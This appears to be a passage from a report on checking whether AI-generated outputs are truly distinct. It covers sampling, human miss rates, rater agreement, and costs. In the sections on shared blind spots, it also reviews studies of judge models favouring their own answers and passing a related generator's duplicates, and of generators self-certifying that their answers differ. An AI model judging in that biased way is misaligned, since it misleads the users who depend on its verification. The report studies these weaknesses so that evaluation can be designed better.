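Human checkers should judge only whether the answers are the same. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) cites earlier research in which people rating the variety of texts often let the quality of the texts influence their ratings. A checker may count a duplicate as a different answer because the second version is better written, so it helps to record quality separately.

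The sampler should pick outputs at random instead of taking the first few. Kirsten and colleagues' models violated their exclusion lists more often in later rounds, so the start of a long list of outputs may contain the fewest violations. It also makes sense for the checker to decide before seeing any similarity scores or the generator's claims that its answers differ, since *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* warns that a machine's verdict can bias the person who uses it.

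### Sampling pairs or sampling outputs

Suppose the teacher needs 100 fair division problems for a workbook. These form 4,950 pairs, of which 10 are duplicates, and no problem is in more than one duplicate pair. A colleague checks a sample and recognises every duplicate pair he sees.

He could draw 100 pairs at random. Any particular duplicate pair has a 100/4,950, or about 2%, chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one of the ten is:

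1 − (1 − 100/4,950)¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Alternatively, he could draw 30 problems at random and compare them all with one another. A particular duplicate pair is in this sample only if both of its problems are, which has a probability of (30/100) × (29/99), or about 8.8%. The chance of finding at least one is then:

1 − (1 − 0.088)¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Both formulas treat the ten pairs as independent. This assumption barely affects the first result, but an exact count raises the second to 62%.

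The advantage comes from comparing each text with all the others in the sample. Thirty problems form 435 pairs, and a random sample of 435 pairs would also contain a duplicate about 60% of the time. But the colleague would have to read nearly the whole workbook to check those pairs. Even 100 random pairs contain 87 different problems on average, and he would see most of them more than once.

The assumption that no problem belongs to two duplicate pairs also matters. Five copies of one problem also form ten duplicate pairs, but they involve only five problems instead of twenty, so a sample of 30 is more likely to miss all ten pairs.

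| | 100 random pairs | 30 random outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Different outputs to read | About 87 | 30 |
| Pairs compared | 100 | 435 |
| Chance of finding a duplicate if ten separate pairs match | 18% | 62% |
| Chance of finding a duplicate if one output appears five times | 18% | 47% |

Sampling outputs is still the better choice in both cases, provided that the colleague can compare 30 problems with one another. When he reaches the thirtieth, he has to compare it with 29 others, mostly from memory. Participants in *Beyond One Output* struggled to see what even five to ten outputs had in common. He can make this easier by writing each problem's method on a card, sorting the cards into piles, and rereading the full text of problems that share a pile. However, if he puts two duplicates in different piles, he may never compare them.

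### What a clean sample shows

In the example, if the colleague reads 100 random pairs, there is about an 82% chance of finding no duplicates, even though the workbook contains ten duplicate pairs.

If a checker finds no duplicates among n pairs drawn independently at random, the true share of duplicate pairs could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If p is the share of duplicate pairs, the chance of seeing none in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is very close to 3.

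If all 100 checked pairs are clean, the upper limit on duplicates is 3%, or roughly 149 of the 4,950 pairs. One problem could appear 17 times, creating 136 duplicate pairs, without exceeding that limit.

To lower the limit to ten duplicate pairs, the colleague would have to check about 1,300 random pairs, more than a quarter of the total, and find no duplicates. (The rule of three gives nearly 1,500, because it ignores how large a share of the pairs he is checking.) To rule out even one duplicate pair with 95% confidence, he would have to check 95% of all the pairs. Random sampling therefore suits clauses that allow some rate of duplicates, but it is a very poor way to certify "no two alike".

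The rule of three doesn't apply to the 435 pairs in a sample of 30 problems, because the pairs overlap and so aren't independent. Applying it anyway would give an upper limit of about 34 duplicate pairs in the workbook. But if one problem appeared 13 times in the workbook, there would be 78 duplicate pairs, and a random sample of 30 would still contain at most one copy about 5% of the time. A sample with no duplicates therefore supports a stronger conclusion if duplicates come in separate pairs than if the generator keeps repeating one idea.

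### Checking the most suspicious pairs

A checker can find more duplicates by looking where they are most likely to be. In an early example from image research, *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) wanted to know how many different pictures a type of image generator could produce. They had a program select the 20 most similar pairs from a batch of generated images, then checked those pairs for duplicates by eye. A batch of 400 images contains 79,800 pairs, so a person saw about one pair in 4,000.

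The birthday paradox test is named after the fact that a group of 23 people has a better than even chance of including two with the same birthday. By the same reasoning, if a generator chooses evenly among N different images, a batch of around √N is fairly likely to contain a repeat. For two of the face generators, batches of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggested that each could produce fewer than 400², or 160,000, different faces. A generator that produced one image far more often than the rest would repeat itself in much smaller batches, however many different images it could produce.

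The check depended on which pairs the program chose. When Arora and Zhang tried it on pictures of bedrooms, the closest pairs tended to be corrupted images that shared a pattern of noise, and the closest clean pairs didn't look alike to a person. An embedding model could go wrong in a similar way with the workbook by selecting problems with the same layout. A problem that reuses an old method in a new setting may rank too low for the colleague to see it.

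A targeted check gives a minimum number of duplicates but doesn't estimate their rate. If 7 of the 20 most similar pairs in the workbook are duplicates, the colleague knows that the whole set contains at least 7. He can't conclude that 35% of all pairs are duplicates, because he checked the pairs most likely to be duplicates. For the same reason, he can't apply the rule of three if he finds none among the 20. To estimate the rate, he has to draw a random sample from the remaining 4,930 pairs and combine the two results.

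### Why people miss rare duplicates

The calculations so far assume a checker who recognises every duplicate, but people often miss things that rarely occur. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original finding, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

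Experiments on fingerprints are closer to a distinctness check, because participants decide whether two items match. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) showed more than 200 trainees and untrained people 100 pairs of prints each. Participants wrongly called 45% of the non-matching pairs a match when half of all pairs were non-matching, and 70% when only 10% were. In a workbook, duplicates are the rare kind, so the corresponding error is to call them distinct. In an earlier experiment with the same prints, people also missed more matches when matches were rare.

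*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* points out that someone who always gives the most common answer can look accurate. If 10 of 4,950 pairs are duplicates, a checker who always answers "different" is right about 99.8% of the pairs but finds none of the duplicates.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average shift.

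The effect was stronger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Spot checkers rarely get such feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them than for participants in these experiments. Caruso and colleagues note that in some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen a category as its members become rarer. A checker who has seen forty distinct pairs in a row might then start calling loosely related problems duplicates.

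*NovAScore* (2024) provides a little direct evidence from text. Two annotators marked facts in articles as new or already covered, then met to settle their disagreements. The researchers had secretly inserted three articles of their own to test them. Of 22 facts that should have counted as repeats, the annotators marked 4 as new, a miss rate of 18%. They made almost no errors on 222 facts that were new. With only 22 repeats, the true miss rate could be from about 5% to 40%.

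If the teacher's colleague missed 30% of the duplicates he checked, his chance of finding one would fall from 18% to 13% with 100 random pairs, and from 62% to 48% with 30 problems. The limit after 100 clean pairs would rise from 3% to 4.3%, or about 212 duplicate pairs.

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people missed just as many rare targets when they searched in pairs or had to respond more slowly. Short periods with feedback in which targets were common reduced misses but increased false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and traced most misses to lapses of attention, which is an argument for short sessions.

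The teacher can measure how often her colleague misses duplicates by planting some, as *NovAScore* did. She rewrites ten of the sampled problems so that the setting changes but the method stays the same, mixes them in, and counts how many he finds. Ten duplicates give only a rough estimate. If he misses three, his true miss rate could be as low as 7% or as high as 65%. Planted duplicates may also be easier to spot than the generator's own, but they would at least expose a checker who accepts every problem as different.

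### How far people agree

Even attentive checkers may disagree. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained models to vary the genre, tone and style of their stories and used a judge model to label these features. To test the judge, they labelled 100 stories by hand. They also recorded four aspects of quality, such as whether a story was complete and followed the prompt.

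| Feature | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and pooled human label |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| Tone | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| Style | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Average for diversity | 84.8% | 85.4% |
| Average for quality | 96.7% | 93.2% |

People agreed less about the features used to measure diversity than about quality, which Solati Dehkordi and Lampos attribute to the subjectivity of genre, tone and style. The number of possible answers may also explain part of the gap. Each quality question had only two, and two people who each passed 95% of stories at random would agree about 90% of the time. Genre had nine options, which makes chance agreement much less likely.

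These labels also each describe a single story, while checking a distinctness clause requires comparing two. If two people agree on the genre of one story 81% of the time, they will agree on both stories in a pair only about 65% of the time, assuming their disagreements are independent. Even when they disagree on a label, they may still agree on whether the two genres differ.

On the diversity features, the judge matched the pooled human label only half a percentage point more often than people matched each other, and the difference disappears for tone. Even a larger difference wouldn't show that the judge was better than a person, because pooling several people's answers cancels some of their individual errors, which makes the pooled label easier to match than any one person's.

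Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

The majority of the three is right 97.2% of the time, since it takes two errors to mislead it. A judge that is also right 90% of the time will agree with the majority in:

0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 ≈ 88%

of cases. The judge is exactly as good as each person but appears to agree with people better than they agree with each other. A judge that is right only 84% of the time would score 82% and appear to be their equal.

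Pooling may explain only part of a judge's lead. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), five people ranked 30 solutions to practical problems by novelty. Their rankings mostly correlated with each other at between 0.33 and 0.57, while a judge model's ranking correlated with their average at 0.80. A sixth person who agreed with the five as much as they agreed among themselves would have correlated with that average at roughly 0.63. The judge therefore seems to have done better than a typical individual, though 30 solutions are too few to be sure.

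Comparing the judge and each person with the same individual is fairer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) does this by holding out one of three human annotators, measuring how often models agree with that person, and using the other two to identify difficult texts. In the studies where people agreed least, agreement between models and the held-out person was about 0.81 when the other two annotators agreed and 0.65 when they didn't. The models also disagreed more with each other on the texts that divided those two annotators. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the text or the instructions, so a team whose checkers disagree on a pair should review the criterion before deciding that a checker is at fault.

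The closest evidence on pairs comes from *GENIE* (2026), which measures how unusual a story is by comparing answers to questions about it, such as who tells it, with the answers for other stories. Four people rated the similarity of 3,000 pairs of answers on a four-point scale, with two people rating each pair. Their agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was 0.76 for questions about point of view but only 0.44 for plot. The judge model again agreed better with the average of the two people's ratings than they did with each other, at 0.66 overall and 0.55 for plot.

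All four had passed a trial round that tested whether they followed the guidelines, so people without that screening would probably agree less. They also compared short answers about one feature at a time, which is easier than reading whole stories and judging only whether the plots are "really different."

### When the checker needs expertise

Anyone can check whether a list repeats a name, but a checker needs expertise when the feature that decides whether two answers differ isn't visible in the text. Someone who doesn't know fair division may not notice that the earlier problems about a shared cake and a divided firm use the same method. For proofs, the checker has to follow the arguments well enough to tell a new method from a rearranged one.

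A sample checked by an expert needs planted duplicates too, because expertise doesn't prevent people from missing rare cases. In the fingerprint experiment by Growns and colleagues, trainees were slightly better at telling matching prints from non-matching ones, but their errors increased just as much when one kind became rare. Caruso and colleagues also found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

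Experts also often disagree about novelty. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) analysed the novelty scores, from 1 to 10, that experts had given 98 research ideas in data collected by Si and colleagues. Two experts gave the same idea the same score only 19.6% of the time, and their scores were within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Experts would probably agree more often about duplicates, because deciding whether two ideas match is easier than scoring novelty on ten levels, but they would be unlikely to agree every time.

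### Whose verdict counts

The case for checking against human judgement is strongest when the clause is about value to a reader. Zhang and colleagues argue that their definition of functional equivalence is intuitive for people but hard for existing similarity measures to capture. Chen and colleagues used a judge model to save money, but still call human evaluation the most reliable way to assess diversity. Any automatic verifier's predictions still have to be tested against readers' judgements.

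The objection to a spot check by one person is that it gives only that person's opinion. If the teacher's colleague says that two problems are the same, another teacher may disagree, even if neither has misread them.

This is a serious problem if the clause refers to readers in general, but not if it refers to a particular person. If the teacher wants five problems that she would find useful, her own judgment is enough, and averaging it with other people's would make it less relevant. If she is writing a workbook for hundreds of pupils, several people who know those pupils should judge each sampled pair. They should report the vote split as well as the majority verdict, because a pair that two of three judges reject may still be worth keeping for a third of the pupils.

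## Where verifier and generator share blind spots

A generator and verifier share a blind spot when the generator tends to produce a kind of duplicate that the verifier tends to miss. This can happen when one model does both jobs, because a model that treats two items as different while writing them may do the same while judging them. Suppose a model writes two cake problems that differ only in a number, because it counts a new number as a new problem. If it later judges the pair, it may apply the same standard and pass both.

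Some duplicates come from oversight rather than a wrong idea of what counts as the same. A model that overlooks a name on an exclusion list may catch the repeat when asked to check. Asking it to check doesn't help with the cake problems if the model considers them different.

### Two miss rates

A verifier's overall miss rate is the share of duplicates in a test set that it passes as distinct. The user needs to know the share it misses among duplicates produced by the generator they are using.

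Suppose that in 68% of a test set's duplicate pairs only names or numbers change, and that in the other 32% an old method reappears in a new setting. A verifier misses 10% of the first kind and 60% of the second, so its overall miss rate is:

0.68 × 0.10 + 0.32 × 0.60 ≈ 26%

This matches the rate of Ju and colleagues' judge model, though the split into two kinds is invented. Now suppose the generator usually avoids changing only names and numbers, so that just 20% of its duplicates are of the first kind. The same verifier misses about half of them:

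0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 50%

The verifier in this example needn't resemble the generator to miss its duplicates. A generator that avoids obvious duplicates leaves the ones that are hard to spot, and these may be hard for every verifier. Switching to an unrelated verifier will help if the first one missed duplicates because it resembles the generator, but may do no better if the duplicates are simply hard to spot.

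### When two verifiers miss the same duplicate

A user may run two verifiers and count a pair as a duplicate if either of them reports it. A duplicate then gets through only if both miss it. If the verifiers have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance of this is:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If both miss 26% of duplicates and their misses are independent, ρ is 0 and the formula gives 0.26², or 6.8%. With a correlation of 0.5, it gives:

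0.26² + 0.5 × 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 16.4%

| Correlation between misses | Duplicates that both verifiers miss | Share of the first verifier's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | 74% |
| 0.25 | 11.6% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 16.4% | 37% |
| 1 | 26% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second verifier still reduces the misses from 26% to 16.4%. But a user who assumed the two verifiers' errors were independent would let through more than twice as many duplicates as expected.

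Two verifiers' misses can be correlated just because some duplicates are harder to catch than others. Suppose two unrelated verifiers each miss 10% of the first kind of duplicate and 60% of the second, and that their misses are independent within each kind. On the test set, 0.68 × 0.10² + 0.32 × 0.60², or 12.2%, of duplicates get past both, which gives a correlation of about 0.28. Of the generator's own duplicates, 29% get past both, which is more than the 26% that each verifier missed alone on the test set.

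### Degrees of separation

Choosing a verifier that is less closely related to the generator removes some possible causes of shared errors, but each choice leaves others.

| Verifier | What the separation removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The generator in the same context | Nothing | The model's idea of sameness and everything it has already written about the items |
| The same model in a fresh context | Its earlier reasoning and its claim that the items differ | The same training, and probably the same idea of sameness |
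| Another model from the same family | Errors peculiar to one model | Much of the training data and many of the developer's choices |
| A model from another provider | One company's private data and training methods | Public text that both models learned from, and possibly training data written by the other company's models |
| An embedding model with a threshold | A written judgement that the generator's explanations could sway | A score that combines topic, method and wording |
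| A person | Errors that come from a model's training | Lapses of attention, the pull of surface variety and any help from AI |

A fresh context hides who wrote the items, but this may not be enough. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tested ways to stop judge models from favouring their own answers. Replacing some words with synonyms reduced this bias, because the judge had partly relied on word choice. But when the judge paraphrased the competing answer, which should have removed differences in style, it favoured its own answer even more. According to the paper, the judge still preferred the answer whose content it agreed with. A model in a fresh context could likewise still count a problem as new when only a number has changed.

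Models from different providers can also be less independent than they look. Perplexity's Decider, which rates text against set criteria, is a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Decider's training code also uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to label artificial examples, though the published records don't show how many. A team using Decider to check GPT-5.6 Sol might think the two were unrelated, even though Decider had partly learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements.

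An embedding model may make different errors from the generator, depending on what the generator varies. If the prompt asks for distinct answers and the generator changes only the setting and wording, the similarity scores of its duplicates may fall below the threshold. In that case the embedding check shares the generator's blind spot, because both treat the duplicates as different answers.

### How often models make the same mistakes

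*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors, covering more than 350 models. It uses results from two public leaderboards and a task in which models rated job applicants' CVs. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. The average was 60%, compared with 33% if each model had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

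Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more on their errors than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard after accounting for other features. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. Two strong models may therefore be less independent than their makers' names suggest, though this isn't a reason to choose a weak judge, because accurate models make fewer errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

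They also used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. A judge then marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, in some cases particularly those from their own company. A judge could miss duplicates in much the same way if it shares the generator's criteria for what counts as the same answer.

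The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Unrelated models will also agree on an answer marked wrong if that answer is especially plausible or the answer key is mistaken.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tried to remove this effect for 18 models from six families. Their first measure asks whether two models, i and j, fail together more often than the difficulty of the questions would predict:

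BEI = (1/T) × Σ aₜ(YᵢₜYⱼₜ − pᵢₜpⱼₜ), summed over all T questions

Here Yᵢₜ is 1 if model i gets question t wrong and 0 if it gets it right. pᵢₜ is the model's expected chance of failing a question of that difficulty, and aₜ is the share of the other models that got the question right, so joint failures on easy questions count most. If two independent models each have a 10% chance of failing a question, both will fail it 1% of the time. Without the weights aₜ, BEI measures the same kind of excess that correlation adds to the formula for two verifiers, after allowing for difficulty.

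The second measure compares how often two models choose the same wrong option with how often other models that failed the question chose it. Kuai and colleagues found significant dependence between models by both measures, within and across model families. GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models that showed dependence across companies.

Three models then judged the other models' answers to new questions. The more a judge depended on another model, the less reliable its approval of that model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation was about 0.5 for both measures (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly) and about 0.45 on a separate set of mathematics problems. This is an association, and the study doesn't identify what caused the dependence.

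The audit had little practical benefit in this experiment. A majority vote of the three judges was right 84.7% of the time. Giving accurate judges more weight raised this to 88.1%, and also giving dependent judges less weight raised it to 88.2%. With 500 test questions, a difference of 0.1 points could easily be chance.

### Different designs, same errors

A judge that works differently doesn't necessarily fail on different items. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language-model judges with two cheaper "decision models", the Decider and TypeSafe's Jev, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. The judges rated essays, dialogue and other texts that people had already rated.

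The researchers gave the items behind 84 of Jev's most confident errors to three low-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's answer. If the errors were independent, about 50% would have matched, since some wrong ratings are common anyway. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors 95% of the time. The low-priced models repeated the Decider's most confident errors 87% of the time, compared with an expected 48%.

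Some of these "errors" may have been reasonable ratings, with the judges sharing one defensible reading and the human label reflecting another. Several people had rated 72 of the 84 items, and they disagreed among themselves on 62 of those. But repeated errors also exceeded the expected rate across all of Jev's errors, and on some items where the human raters were unanimous.

A judge model can also agree with what a model reports about itself when people don't. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models to describe their own behaviour, then had 151 people and three judge models rate samples of it. No judge model rated models from its own provider. For responsiveness, which covers how far a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18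 with people's.

The other four traits didn't show this gap clearly, and the result comes from one statistical test without a correction for multiple comparisons. Contreras calls it suggestive rather than established. If the result holds more widely, a generator's claim that its answers are distinct and a judge's agreement with that claim aren't two independent pieces of evidence.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

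Researchers have studied a related problem, self-preference, in much more detail. The most recent large study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), found it in every model tested. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 620 medical questions from doctors, then ranked all the answers to each question without being told which model wrote them.

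For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. If the other judges placed an answer fourth on average and its author placed it third, the difference was 1. All the judges ranked the same answers, so a model doesn't appear biased merely because it writes well. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 0.09 places, so being told who wrote an answer can't be the main cause.

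Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found a much more mixed pattern among 20 models. They compared answers that two other models had scored as almost equal in quality, and recorded how often a judge chose its own answer whichever answer was shown first. From that rate they subtracted how often the judge consistently chose a given answer when neither was its own. The difference was positive for eight models, negative for nine and close to zero for three. It ranged from 31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to choose other models' answers.

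The two studies don't necessarily conflict. They tested different models on different tasks, and Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge which answers were equally good. If those two judges rated a model's answers too low, that model's justified preference for its own answers would look like bias.

Other studies also give mixed results:

- *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with human labels and with six control judges, and reports self-preference for most of the related judges and generators it tested.
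- *M-GATE* (2026) finds a clear preference for the same company's models in only one of three judges, Google's. It notes that comparing judges with one another can't reveal a bias that all of them share.
- In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices by five older models. They generally preferred text written by a model to text written by a person, but showed no detectable extra preference for their own. The data could probably have revealed an extra preference of 5 percentage points, but not one of 2 or 3.

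It is also unclear whether stronger models are fairer judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less self-preference in larger models, but Yang and colleagues found that more capable models often showed no less of it, and sometimes more.

Judges can show little self-preference when their task is precise. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, gave judges the correct answer to each question and asked whether a model's answer matched it. They counted cases in which a model accepted its own answer while all six other judges rejected it. This happened for less than 1% of the answers checked from three of the four models, and for 5.8% from the smallest Llama model. All four were older open models. Giving judges a list of known methods might similarly reduce shared errors about proofs, since they could compare each proof with the list.

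A strong self-preference wouldn't necessarily make a judge model miss duplicates. Both cake problems come from the same generator, so a preference for that generator's text favours neither problem over the other. The preference could matter if it made the judge less likely to fault the list as a whole. Shared errors are the more direct concern, because they may lead a judge to pass a duplicate even when it doesn't favour the generator.

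### Evidence about distinctness itself

These studies examine whether answers are correct or good, or how a model behaves. None tests whether judges miss duplicates produced by a related model, so applying their results to distinctness is an inference. No published study appears to have compared how often a model misses its own duplicates with how often it misses duplicates from other sources.

The closest test, in *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), compared a judge model with human annotators on whether two records of a model's reasoning, written in different languages, followed the same reasoning. The judge matched the human majority on only 42% of the items. In one case, the model ruled out every wrong option in one record and went straight to the right one in the other. The annotators unanimously called the records substantially different, but the judge called them the same, which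 is a false alarm rather than a missed duplicate. The result shows that a judge and people can differ systematically in what they count as the same reasoning, but it doesn't show that the judge shared its standard with the model that wrote the records.

Phrasing can also affect a judge's verdict. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports that language models sometimes contradicted themselves about a solution's creativity when only its wording changed. A judge with this weakness might treat a reworded duplicate as new, whichever model wrote it.

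Judge models don't always agree about variety, which suggests they don't share all their standards. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed well with other judges about the novelty of answers, but it was the most lenient judge of their diversity and the one that agreed least with the others. The paper also warns that agreement among judge models shows consistency, not correctness.

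### What people may miss too

A human checker doesn't share the generator's training but may still be misled by the features it varies. Tan and colleagues found that asking for variety changed surface features of practice problems more than the tasks themselves. Names, settings and wording are easy for a generator to change, and readers notice them first. The teacher's colleague might therefore pass a cake problem and a business problem as different because he recognises their settings before he works out their methods. This is plausible, but how often it happens is unknown. He can reduce the risk by replacing names and numbers with placeholders before comparing the problems.

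A human check may lose much of its independence if the checker uses AI. If a colleague comparing two problems pastes them into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the user receives a judge model's decision under a person's name. If the chatbot runs on the generator's model, the check is no more independent than a fresh conversation with the generator. Asking the chatbot for summaries carries a similar risk, because they may emphasise the new setting and leave out the shared method.

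Two people who use the same chatbot may also agree because they copied the same error. The teacher can ask checkers to record their own verdicts before they consult a model, and to state which model they used. She can then see how often they changed their verdicts after consulting it.

### Testing for a shared blind spot

Planted duplicates, such as those the teacher mixes into her colleague's sample, measure how often a verifier misses duplicates that a person wrote. They don't show how often it misses the generator's own. A test for a shared blind spot needs both kinds of source:

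1. Two or more models answer the same requests, each with the same distinctness clause.
2. People who don't use AI and don't know which model wrote what label pairs of outputs as same or different. They choose the pairs at random, because choosing only those that a verifier has already reported would leave out its misses.
3. Each model judges all the labelled pairs in a fresh context, without seeing who wrote them.
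4. For each verifier, the researchers calculate the miss rate on its own duplicates and on every other model's. They also record false alarms, since a verifier that calls every pair "same" misses nothing.

Suppose the test includes models A and B, with these results:

| | Verifier A misses | Verifier B misses |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates written by A | 45% | 35% |
| Duplicates written by B | 25% | 35% |

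Verifier A misses 20 percentage points more of its own duplicates than of B's, but A's duplicates are also harder. To separate the two effects, the researchers can adapt Żatuchin's method by taking the verifiers' average miss rate on their own duplicates and subtracting their average miss rate on each other's. The result is (45% + 35%)/2 − (25% + 35%)/2, or 10 points. The other 10 points of A's gap reflect how hard its duplicates are. Comparing only verifier A's two rates would have made the effect look twice as large, while comparing only verifier B's would have hidden it.

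About 175 duplicates from each model would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, if the verifiers' misses are independent. If one pair in ten is a duplicate, they would have to label about 1,750 pairs per model. The labelling needs particular care, because if the labellers overlook duplicates with convincing new settings, the test will leave out the pairs that a shared blind spot is most likely to involve.

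With only two models, the result might be peculiar to that pair. Żatuchin tests for a general own-model effect by reassigning which verifier counts as each generator's "own" in every possible way and checking how often the reassigned data produce an equally large difference. Four models allow 24 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or 4.2%. Three models allow only six, too few to reach the 5% level.

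Adding models also helps more than adding pairs. In Żatuchin's calculations, five models with 200 trials per combination have a 66% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Raising the trials to 1,000 increases that chance to 81%, while using eight models with 200 trials increases it to 86%. Including at least two models from each provider would help separate a model's blind spots from those of its family. An embedding program and a person who took no part in the labelling can judge the same pairs. Neither wrote any of the duplicates, so their miss rates help show which generator's duplicates are hard for unrelated verifiers too.

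## What each verifier costs

Checking the same 100 outputs can cost less than a cent or several thousand dollars. The price depends mainly on whether the verifier is a machine or a person, and on whether it reads each output once or rereads it for every comparison.

### Prices for one task

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates 2,500 tokens for a web page of 10 kilobytes, or roughly four characters per token. Suppose a generator has written 100 outputs of 200 tokens (about 130 words) each, for a total of 20,000 tokens.

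As of October 2026, Anthropic's mid-priced model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, costs $2 per million input tokens (the text it reads) and $10 per million output tokens (the text it writes). At these prices, writing the 100 outputs costs 20 cents.

**Self-certification.** If the user asks the generator to review its list in the same conversation, the generator rereads the 20,000 tokens, which costs 4 cents. Writing a ten-token label for each output adds 1 cent.

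**A judge model.** A judge that reads the whole list in one pass also costs about 5 cents. A judge that compares pairs reads about 700 tokens per call, 400 for the two outputs and 300 for the request, criterion and examples. If it writes 50 tokens per verdict, the 4,950 pairs cost:

4,950 × (700 × $2 + 50 × $10) / 1,000,000 ≈ $9.41

That is 47 times the cost of generating the outputs. Running every pair in both orders doubles the price, though Anthropic offers a 50% discount for requests that can wait. Sorting all the outputs into several known kinds would cost about 15 cents in total, assuming 500 input tokens and 50 output tokens for each.

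A judge that reasons before it answers costs more. Google, for example, includes "thinking tokens" in its output price. At Sonnet's prices, 500 tokens of reasoning per pair would raise the total from $9.41 to about $34.

For an **embedding threshold**, an embedding model processes each output once. OpenAI's list price for *text-embedding-3-large* is $0.13 per million tokens, so the whole set costs about a quarter of a cent. The program then compares the vectors itself. With 3,072 numbers per vector, the 4,950 comparisons take about 15 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

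**A person.** At 30 seconds a pair, a person needs about 41 hours to compare all the pairs. *What is your pricing?*, from the research recruitment platform Prolific, recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour. Prolific charges companies a fee of about 43% on top, which brings the cost to $17.14 an hour, or $707 in total. For experts, Mercor, which supplies specialists to AI developers, gives an average contracted rate of $90 an hour, or about $3,700 for the job.

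Thirty seconds is only a rough guess, because the time per judgement varies widely with the task:

- In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students each checked about 3,600 model answers against known correct answers in six hours, or one every 6 seconds.
- In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), 5,000 human labels for comments on TikTok cost $416 at £9 an hour, which implies about 25 seconds each if the total covers only wages. A label from GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent, compared with 8.3 cents for a human one.
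- In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), paid crowdworkers took 129 seconds to mark up each text. A thousand texts cost about $500, compared with $3.60 for a language model, o3-mini.

Reading one output for this task takes about 30 seconds. The estimate therefore holds only if the checker already remembers the other output, as she might when comparing it with many others in a row.

### From 10 outputs to 1,000

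The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger sets, with the same length of output and the same prices.

| Verifier | 10 outputs | 100 outputs | 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification, or a judge reading the list once | $0.005 | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| Judge sorting outputs into known kinds | $0.015 | $0.15 | $1.50 |
| Judge comparing every pair | $0.09 | $9.41 | $949 |
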